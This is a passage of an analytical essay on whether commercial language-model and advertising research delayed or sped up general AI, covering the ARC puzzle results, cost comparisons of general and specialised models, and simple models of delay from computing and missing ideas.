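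Language models and similar generative systems received nearly half of all AI funding in 2023, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. That is a large share for one family of methods. Most of the remaining money surely went to practical products rather than to rival theories of intelligence.

### Other routes, and who pays for them

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing for work on neural networks, agreed with Chollet about where language models lead. Freethink quotes LeCun as calling them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory data. Predicting every pixel of the next video frame is hopeless, because too much of it is random. If a camera pans across a room, nobody could predict the pattern on a carpet that hasn't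 come into view, but it is possible to predict that there will be a floor and that the table will stay where it is. LeCun's systems therefore try to predict a summary of what comes next, leaving out the unpredictable details. A machine that could do this well might be able to plan by predicting the results of its actions.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a different complaint on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. He called language models a dead end because they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. A child who drops a cup finds out whether it breaks, but a model trained on text about cups has nothing comparable to check itself against. Sutton thinks learning needs a goal and real consequences, and he wants agents that keep learning from their own experience for as long as they run.

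Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, at least in mathematics and programming. But Sutton's point about learning throughout a lifetime still applies, because developers mostly stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it.

When LeCun dismissed language models, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, an advertising company that had been paying him to work on alternatives for a decade. He left at the end of 2025, after Meta had reorganised its AI work around catching up in language models. This looks like the crowding out that Chollet described, inside one company. In 2026, investors put about $1 billion into LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, to build the kind of system he had been arguing for. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and shares Sutton's view of experience, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about $1 billion. Chollet and Knoop had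 started a laboratory, Ndea, which they discussed on The MAD Podcast's *Chasing Real AGI* (2025). It works on program synthesis, in which a machine solves a problem by writing a small program for it.

Alphabet spends $2 billion on servers, buildings and other capital projects in about four days. But $2 billion is more than DeepMind lost between 2017 and 2019, when it produced AlphaZero and the first AlphaFold. By DeepMind's standard, the two companies together have enough money for a serious attempt.

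The obvious reply to Chollet is that researchers pursuing other routes have funding because of language models. Before ChatGPT, few investors would have put $1 billion into a company with a theory about video but no product. Investors did so in 2026 because they had seen how much money a general system could make and didn't want to miss the next one. Public money would not have replaced private investment. Ahmed and colleagues put the AI budgets of America's civilian agencies at $1.5 billion in 2021, when companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI.

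This reply applies better to famous researchers like LeCun and Silver than to others. A young, unknown researcher with an equally good idea has to compete for staff with companies that pay millions, and for chips with companies that order them by the hundred thousand. Commercial success has made it easier for famous researchers to try something different and probably harder for everyone else, but nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

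### Stepping stones

Another reply is that aiming straight at general intelligence might not have been any faster. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. The people who developed vacuum tubes, for example, weren't trying to build computers, and someone in 1850 who funded only research that looked like computing would have missed vacuum tubes. Stanley also co-founded Geometric Intelligence with Gary Marcus, so admirers of big data aren't the only people who hold this view.

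Their argument grew out of an experiment with simulated robots in a maze. The usual method breeds new robots from whichever ones finish closest to the exit. If the maze has a dead end right beside the exit, the robots that drive into it get the best scores and the search gets stuck there. Lehman and Stanley instead ignored the exit and bred from robots that finished somewhere new. The robots soon ran out of new places inside the dead ends and had to go further. In the harder of two mazes, rewarding novelty produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 of 40 when closeness to the exit was rewarded.

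Narrow commercial work contributed a lot to language models. GPT-3 used the transformer, which was first developed for machine translation, and was trained on GPUs, a kind of chip first developed for video games. A committee set up in 2005 to build general intelligence would probably have funded cognitive architectures, and there is no sign that these would have led to general intelligence sooner.

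There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the maze. Its designers built it to mislead the usual method, and many problems aren't like that. We also remember the inventions that led to others, such as the vacuum tube, and forget the ones that didn't, which must outnumber them by hundreds to one.

More importantly, the argument supports having many people pursue different things for their own reasons, not advertising in particular. An ad company that accepts or rejects every change according to normalized entropy is doing what failed in the maze, because it rewards closeness to a single target. The web economy did support a variety of research when its profits paid for work on translation, speech recognition and Go. But if nobody can tell in advance which research will lead to general intelligence, Chollet was right to worry when everyone started doing some variation of one thing.

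### What happened to Chollet's puzzles

Chollet backed his criticism with a test, ARC, and prize money for passing it. Each ARC puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and the solver must produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. For example, every red square might move down until it hits something. People usually see the rule quickly. Freethink reports that in June 2024 the best AI system solved 34% of the puzzles, while most people could solve 84%. Chollet said on the podcast that existing technology had reached a plateau and that beating ARC would take new ideas. The prize was meant to draw researchers towards those ideas, and winners had to make their work public.

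Chollet was right that making language models bigger wouldn't be enough. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that even GPT-4.5, a very large model, reached only about 10%. The breakthrough came from what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system does extra work on the new problem instead of relying only on what it learned beforehand. He thinks research turned in this direction in 2024.

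But the new ideas didn't replace language models. One of the best entries in 2024, by Jack Cole, used a small language model and trained it further on each puzzle before answering. Chollet described this as effectively a form of program synthesis, in which the language model supplies millions of useful building blocks and the extra training combines a few of them. Language models, which he had called an off-ramp, were therefore already contributing to the approach he favoured.

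The later contests went the same way. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered, and the winner solved 24% of a harder second set of puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that Chollet and Knoop set up to run the contests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial language model, solved 37.6%, but the comparison isn't fair because Claude cost $2.20 a puzzle and the winning entry 20 cents. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving 95.8% of the second set. In that year's open contest on a third version, ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone award to a system built around a small open language model that writes and runs Python programs. Either language models are useful for this, or the crowding out has gone so far that even people competing for a prize for new ideas have nothing else to start from. The results fit both explanations, but the first is simpler.

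The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was meant to be much harder. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026.

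| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI measured the 38.3% score itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the two standard scores for November.

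The two setups differ mostly in memory. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

The adapted setup would count as cheating if it contained hints about the games. The Decoder describes an earlier system in which people had written a strategy for Claude Opus 4.6. The system scored 97.1% on the game they wrote the strategy for and zero on an unfamiliar one, another case of engineers doing the thinking for the model. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because the model still has to work out every game itself. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings were acceptable as long as companies reported them and their cost clearly. ARC Prize still thinks a future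 AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, and no model in the table does.

While playing, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, rules for how they interacted and lists of planned moves. In the adapted setup at its highest effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

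ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most jobs. But the critic designed these puzzles to expose what language models lacked, and systems built on language models now solve them better than most people. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models led away from general intelligence, unless the reasoning and memory that developers added count as a different approach.

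Chollet's own forecasts make it harder for him to argue that another approach would have reached AGI sooner. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five, which puts it at around 2030. If OpenAI had delayed AGI by the five to ten years he claimed, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. But in 2020 the best program solved about 20% of his original puzzles, and no rival to language models was anywhere near general intelligence. Either the delay was much smaller than he said, or work on language models has since made up for a good part of it.

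## Does the market reward general systems or specialised ones?

Most AI researchers now work in industry, so their work depends partly on what customers will pay for. If customers pay more for specialised systems, commercial demand will keep drawing research away from general ones, and advertising is the largest example of this. If customers pay more for general systems, demand will draw research towards them instead.

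### When one general model becomes cheaper

A specialised model usually costs less to train than a general one, and less to run because it is smaller. It is also easier to test. A developer can check an invoice reader against 10,000 old invoices, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot. But the owner of a general model can train it once and then use it for many tasks.

Suppose a company wants to automate several tasks, each with 100 million requests over the life of the models. These costs are invented:

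| Cost | One general model | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $100 million, once | $2 million for each task |
| Adapting the model to each task | $0.1 million | – |
| Running cost per request | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |

Running costs come to $1 million a task for the general model and $0.1 million for a specialised one. For n tasks, the totals in millions of dollars are

general = 100 + 1.1n

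specialised = 2.1n

The totals are equal at 100 tasks. With 10 tasks, the general model costs $111 million and the specialised ones $21 million. With 500 tasks, the general model costs $650 million and the specialised ones $1,050 million.

The number of requests matters as much as the number of tasks. On each extra task, the general model saves $1.9 million in preparation but costs 0.9 cents more per request. At 200 million requests a task, the net saving per task shrinks from $1 million to $0.1 million, so the company needs 1,000 tasks to break even instead of 100. Above about 211 million requests a task, the general model costs more however many tasks there are.

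Few companies have a hundred suitable tasks, but a supplier can train the general model and sell it to all of them. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, a supplier trains a model when

(price − running cost per use) × expected lifetime use ≥ training cost

If the supplier in this example charges 1.5 cents a request, it earns half a cent on each and recovers its $100 million after 20 billion requests, the total from 200 customers with one task each. Each customer pays $1.6 million, including adaptation, instead of the $2.1 million a specialised model would have cost. So a company with a single narrow task can still be better off with a general model.

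*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) says that adapting a general model to one field is much easier than broadening a specialised one. It describes an industry in which some companies train general models and others build products on them. An AI tax adviser may therefore be a general model with some instructions and documents added, so customers who prefer specialised products may still be paying for general models.

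### Bloomberg's model and a programming contest

Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried to combine the benefits of general and specialised models. It trained a language model with 50 billion parameters on more than 700 billion tokens from public text and from financial documents it had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (2023) explains that most of the company's uses were in finance, and that earlier specialised models had suggested general ones couldn't replace them.

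Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 and with small models each trained for one task. The first four rows below give F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses right answers or adds wrong ones. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for the task |
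|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts on a given aspect | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company figures | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. Some of the tests had been public for years, so GPT-4 may also have been trained on them.

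The small models won easily at classifying headlines and finding names, where the possible labels are fixed in advance. But the small model for names depended heavily on its training data. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when researchers trained the same kind of model on general text instead of financial agreements. BloombergGPT was less capable than GPT-4 at reasoning and less closely fitted to each task than the small models.

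OpenAI made a cleaner comparison between its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company prepared o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, by training it further on programming and designing a procedure for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that produced the same outputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit.

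OpenAI then tried the same problems on o3, a newer general model with more reinforcement learning and no procedure designed for contests:

| Model | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Olympiad points with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work. It wrote a slow but simple program and compared the outputs with those of the fast one, so it no longer needed the engineers' procedure.

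Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but OpenAI's next general model, o3, erased that lead within months. Because o3 had much more training, this doesn't show that a general model wins with equal resources. It would still be a serious problem for a company that had hoped to sell the specialised model for several years.

### Medicine

Medical models show much the same pattern. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical questions and tasks. General models led, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first on questions with checkable answers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first on open-ended ones. But most of the medical models beat the general models they were built from. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a win rate of 46.1% against the other models, and its medical version had 50.2%.

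One of the specialised models, Baichuan-M2, also beat the general model it was built from, by 55.2% to 50.0% on the checkable questions. But a newer general model of about the same size had already reached 55.9% on those questions, though Baichuan-M2 still beat it on open-ended ones.

Whether specialisation seems worthwhile depends heavily on which general model is used for comparison. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that small specialised models often beat much larger general ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently beat medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 39.2%, though a 27-billion-parameter medical model roughly matched the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 6%. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), general models averaged 37.3% on questions about experiments, while science models averaged 25.0%, but this comparison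 doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) tested two pairs of models on medical images, each with a general model and a specialised one of the same size. The general models did better on every type of image. This is better evidence, but the models in one pair came from different developers, who may differ in skill or data.

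Specialised training can also damage a model's other abilities. In *MeditronFO* (2026), average scores on general tests fell for four of six models after medical training. The average for the largest model, Apertus-70B, fell from 53.6% to 42.7%, mostly because it became worse at following instructions. A hospital might not want a model that knows more medicine but ignores a request to list only a patient's current drugs.

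### Where specialised models still lead

Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is the clearest case in which specialised models remain far ahead. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four general models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without using other software. They scored each answer by how closely the predicted shape matched the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. Across three sets of proteins, the general models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22. A chain that turned at random at each step scored about 0.14, and ESMFold, a specialised program, scored between 0.75 and 0.90.

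However, a scientist would not normally use a general model this way. The scientist could let it run a protein-folding program and explain the result. This would bring the specialised program more users and make the general model more useful.

Liu and colleagues also built a language model that passes its own internal description of a protein to a folding program. The resulting structures were no more accurate than those produced by sending a specialised model's description straight to the program, and were less accurate for long proteins. The language model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 77.4% to 70.3% after its protein training.

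Two months earlier, many of the same researchers had found the opposite side effect. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026), they trained a language model on questions about 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a chain touch. Its average score on ten general tests rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, and it improved on all ten. Training on questions with shuffled answers gave no such gain, so the model had learned something from the protein shapes. A similar experiment on a Google model, however, produced no improvement.

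This is evidence against the broadest form of the dead-end claim, because it shows that narrow data can improve general ability. Click data is unlikely to help in the same way, though. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but an advertiser's records lack most of what decides a click.

General models may also be catching up in other parts of biology. *AssayBench* (2026) found that general models predicted which genes would matter in a laboratory experiment better than biology models did. But their scores fell more on the newest experiments than a small specialised model's did, perhaps because their training data covered the older ones. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that leading models identify functional parts of a protein well above chance, but it didn't compare them with specialised tools.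 The models were also as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers.

### Small models inside agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often calling a language model at each one. Many steps are simple, so paying for a leading model every time can waste money. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running language models, cites a 2025 estimate by Peter Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls in three agent systems.

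Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested this idea on a working home-automation system. They compared Claude Sonnet 5, which they paid to use over the internet, with Gemma4 26B, which ran on their own computer:

| Step | Gemma4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the type of request | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Choosing a category of action | 96.4% | 92.9% |
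| Operating the right devices | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Planning an automation | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Writing code for it | 80.0% | 100% |

Only the difference in writing code was statistically clear. In a live test, the system succeeded on 39 of 43 requests both when Claude handled every step and when Claude did only the planning and coding. The second setup incurred 28% of the fees of the first, but that figure excludes the cost of the computer and its electricity. The sample of 43 requests is also too small to rule out a modest difference in quality.

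Cheap models can also fail in ways that don't show up in an average score. When people asked for devices that weren't in the building, one small model operated something else 87% of the time. Claude made a similar mistake, switching on every light in the house when someone asked for an automation that needed a door sensor that wasn't there.

Gemma4 26B is a small general model, so the experiment doesn't show a return to narrow AI. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a split between cheap models for routine work and expensive ones for difficult reasoning, but that doesn't show a return to narrow AI either. It compares Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, with DeepSeek-R1, at about $2.19 at launch. Both are general models, and customers choose between them on price and quality.

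### The case for choosing specialisation

Some researchers think developers should specialise even if the market prefers general systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with goals of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, translates a document and stops. The collection could be generally intelligent, and could include services that develop new services, without any one of them pursuing an open-ended goal.

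Developers have mostly built many services on a few general models, for the reason given in the cost example. A reader of Drexler might have expected them to train a separate model for each service. But many of the services they have built are still bounded in Drexler's sense, so a general model doesn't have to be a system with unlimited goals.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is more worried about where the market is heading. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent that combination by limiting the computing power AI systems may use and making developers strictly liable for harm. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which could be very capable, or even fairly general, provided it didn't have all three properties at a high level.

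Aguirre doesn't expect companies to choose this on their own. He thinks they are pursuing AGI because replacing human labour could win them a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. He sees delaying AGI as the purpose of the policy, whereas the critics of advertising see delay as a drawback.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that specialisation is also the better research goal. They point out that people aren't general either, since even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess by a computer's standards. They also argue that, with limited resources, a system that has to handle both protein folding and laundry folding is unlikely to beat specialists at either.

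They support this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. The theorem is correct, but nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them. Real problems in tax, chemistry and programming have much more in common, including arithmetic and the need to read instructions.

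Their argument from limited resources is stronger, because training on one task can make a model worse at another, as the medical models showed. But a general model can have a larger budget than a specialised one. In the invented example, developers spend $100 million on training the general model and $2 million on each specialised one. Even if only 5% of the general model's training helped with a particular task, that would be $5 million, more than the specialised model's entire training budget.

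Goldfeder and colleagues are also less opposed to generality than their title suggests. They want systems that can quickly learn any useful task, and they accept that one system could contain specialised parts. Many people would call such a system general.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum post, offers a bet that 1,000 narrow networks would beat one AGI on any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing. On those terms it might be a good bet for a fixed objective, but customers' money buys general models more data and computing, an advantage the bet rules out. The post also claims that a network whose weights no longer change can't carry out a multi-stage plan because it can't keep track of which steps it has completed. Developers have since solved this by giving the model a written record of its earlier steps.

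### Customers want whole jobs done

The main commercial objection to narrow tools is that most jobs consist of many different tasks. Suppose paying an invoice takes 20 steps, and a company has narrow tools for 18 of them. Somebody still has to notice when the other two come up, find out what has happened so far and finish the work. A supplier whose system can do all 20 steps can charge for the whole job. The supplier then has a reason to add unusual cases, such as a disputed delivery, and each addition makes the system more general.

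In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that systems restricted to giving information will be less useful and less valuable than systems that can act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly says that laboratories are working on agents because users want them. But a system can act independently without being general. An ad auction makes billions of decisions without human approval, all of them about ads. Customers push developers towards generality when they want varied work done.

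Long jobs also favour reliable models. In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) compare a small model that gets each step right 95% of the time with a larger one that gets it right 99% of the time but uses ten times the energy. If one wrong step ruins a job, the small model completes a 20-step job 36% of the time and the larger one 82%. Even counting failed attempts, the small model uses less energy per completed job at that length. For jobs longer than about 56 steps, it uses more because it has to start again so often.

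Siraj and Barbati tested 15 models on two artificial tasks and found that small models can lose their energy advantage as jobs get longer. On 20-step jobs, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed job as one with 27 billion. On 100-step jobs, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. Small models would compare better if an agent could detect a mistake and repeat only that step.

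A general agent may not take over all the work. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents bid for work on financial questions. One agent had all four available tools, yet specialised agents kept winning auctions. The general agent's instructions had become broad and cautious as it tried to cover everything. A company can create specialised agents like these by changing their tools and instructions, without training a new model.

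There is little direct evidence on whether customers prefer general or specialised systems when both can do the job. But many customers do pay for general models, which bring in nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

### Advertising is an unusual customer

In 2025, Google and Meta's combined advertising revenue was more than twenty times OpenAI's total revenue. Advertisers paid mainly to reach people, not for the prediction software, so that revenue doesn't measure the market value of narrow AI. But it gives both companies a strong reason to keep improving their click predictors.

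Ranking ads suits a specialised model in almost every way. The target stays the same, so engineers can test each new version against recent clicks. Predictions have to arrive within milliseconds, and the volume is high. An advertising company making a billion predictions a day would pass the 211 million requests in the invented example in about five hours.

The background work, such as judging whether an ad suits a search, is more varied and less urgent, so Microsoft could use a system based on a general language model for it. An advertising company can therefore have good commercial reasons to use general AI for some work while keeping a narrow model for the auction.

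If general models became cheaper, companies would use them for more of the work, but probably not for the ranking itself. Even if the difference in running cost in the example fell a hundredfold, the specialised model would still be cheaper for any task that needs more than about 21 billion predictions. At a billion predictions a day, the company would reach that number in three weeks.

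## How large could the delay or the speed-up be?

No one can directly measure whether keeping chips and engineers on click prediction delays general intelligence by weeks or decades, because we have no world without advertising to compare with ours. Simple arithmetic can still show which assumptions lead to which answers. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come with a source.

### If computing is what's missing

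Suppose general intelligence arrives once developers have enough effective computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective computing as the computing used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods and data. If a new method halves the computing needed to reach some level of ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective computing.

Now suppose that effective computing grows by a constant factor every year and that advertising permanently takes a share d of it. The field reaches the threshold later by

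delay in years = −ln(1 − d) / g

where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective computing grows fourfold a year, g is about 1.39:

| Share lost to advertising | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 90% | 20 months |

With resources doubling every six months, losing half of them delays progress by six months. Losing even 90% delays it by less than two years, because growth this fast soon makes up for almost any fixed loss.

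A change in the growth rate of computing power matters much more than the share of chips that advertising uses. A millionfold increase takes about 20 years if computing power doubles every year and about 10 years if it quadruples. If advertising money made that difference, it brought general intelligence forward by ten years, while using half the chips delayed it by only six months.

Ten years probably overstates advertising's effect, though, because it assumes that nobody else would ever have paid for faster growth. Suppose instead that advertising money raised annual growth from twofold to fourfold for only three years, after which other investors would have paid for fourfold growth anyway. The world with advertising is then eight times ahead, which is 18 months of growth at the fourfold rate. Investors in the other world could close some of that gap by starting with bigger budgets. This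 version looks closer to what happened, given how much money OpenAI and Anthropic raised after 2019 without relying on advertising.

### Measured growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Our World in Data reports growth of about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for a broader set of notable models.

The gain from better methods is much harder to measure. *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls. One 2024 study estimated the gain from better methods in pretraining at threefold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 64. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the cost of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is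 between twofold and fiftyfold.

These figures give quite different delays for the loss of half the computing:

| What grows | Yearly growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing only | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing, with methods improving threefold | 15× | 3.1 months |
| Computing, with methods improving tenfold | 50× | 2.1 months |

The lower two rows assume that researchers would find better methods just as quickly with half the chips, which is doubtful because they need chips to test their ideas. If progress in methods depends entirely on computing, a world that always had half as much computing would reach each advance one doubling time later, so the delay goes back up to 5.2 months however fast methods improve.

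Older figures from Google and Facebook suggest that ranking and recommendation made up between a quarter and a half of their AI training work. If the whole field had lost that share of its computing to these systems, and all of it would otherwise have gone to general AI, the delay would be between two and five months. This is close to a worst case at current growth rates, since the companies bought many of the chips with advertising revenue.

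The delay would be longer if the computing power used for training grew more slowly. It can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, losing half the computing power would cause a nine-month delay.

Bigger budgets explain most of the growth in computing used for training so far. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance each dollar buys in chips has risen about 1.49-fold. Together, these imply growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in computing. If budgets had stayed flat, a millionfold increase in computing would take about 35 years instead of just under nine. Nobody expects that budgets would have stayed flat without advertising, but the gap is so wide that even a modest effect of advertising on budgets could outweigh the delay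 from using chips for ads.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth of this measure, because slower growth in computing means smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

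They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. In that scenario, agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay grows to seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. Their evidence for the underlying relationship comes from only two families of models, with signs of levelling off among the largest models. They also assume that research depends on computing rather than on people. This assumption helps the case of advertising's defenders, who can point to the chips that advertising paid for, but critics say the shortage is of people with the right ideas.

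### If an idea is missing

Suppose that general intelligence needs one discovery that nobody has made, and that more chips can't replace it. If 200 researchers are looking for it and each has a 0.05% chance of finding it in a given year, the yearly chance is about 10% and the expected wait is

1 / (200 × 0.0005) = 10 years

Suppose 200 researchers are working on general intelligence, the expected wait is 10 years, and the wait is inversely proportional to the number of researchers. If advertising companies hire away 100 of them, the expected wait doubles to 20 years. If advertising profits pay for another 100 instead, it falls to under seven years.

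These are averages, and luck matters a great deal. The chance of success within five years is 39% with 200 researchers and still 22% with 100. So nobody could tell from a single history whether hiring away half the researchers had caused the delay.

Chollet's claim that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years makes sense only in a model like this, where progress depends on finding a missing idea. Losing half of a small group of researchers is then enough to cause such a delay. If computing were the obstacle, and effective computing grew fivefold a year, a five-year delay would require cutting the field's effective computing to 1/3,125 of what it would otherwise have been.

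The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. The delay is small if the 100 who leave for advertising were never likely to find the idea, but it could be very long if they include the one person who would have found it. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of the search, although several may try the same thing.

A hundred people leaving matters a lot if only a few hundred are searching for the idea, as Voss and Jovanović's narrow count implies, but much less if tens of thousands of people across machine learning each have a much smaller chance of finding it.

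### When both are needed

The same advertising business can speed up the growth of computing and slow down the search for ideas. If general intelligence needs both a millionfold increase in computing and the missing idea, it arrives when the later of the two does. Let T be the years until there is enough computing and λ the yearly rate of finding the idea. The expected arrival is then

T + e^(−λT) / λ

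The second term is the extra wait if the computing is ready and nobody has found the idea. Here are four cases, all invented:

| Case | Computing ready | Researchers searching | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising business | 20 years | 200 | 21.4 years |
| Advertising speeds up computing and hires half the researchers | 10 years | 100 | 22.1 years |
| Advertising speeds up computing and hires a quarter of them | 10 years | 150 | 16.3 years |
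| Advertising speeds up computing and pays for 100 more | 10 years | 300 | 11.5 years |

In the second case the two effects nearly cancel, and advertising delays general intelligence by about nine months on average. But advertising makes both early and late arrival more likely. Without advertising, general intelligence can't arrive before year 20, because there isn't enough computing power. With advertising, there is a 63% chance that it arrives by then, but also a 14% chance that it takes more than 40 years, compared with 2% without advertising.

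The estimated speed-up becomes a delay if computing would have grown threefold a year without advertising, rather than twofold. Enough computing would then have been available in about 12.6 years, and AGI would be expected in 15.4 years. In that case, hiring away half the researchers delays AGI by almost seven years. So two people who agree about how many researchers went into advertising can disagree about whether it delayed AGI, because they have different expectations of how much other investors would have spent on computing.

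### Ideas that need computing

The table treats computing and ideas as independent, which is probably wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better level, so the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing.

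They also removed later improvements from the transformer, such as newer ways of representing word order. Most of these gave less than a twofold gain each, and the gain from each was about the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023. At that level, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

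Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and that better data may explain much of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, so money can buy some of the progress that seems to depend on the supply of ideas.

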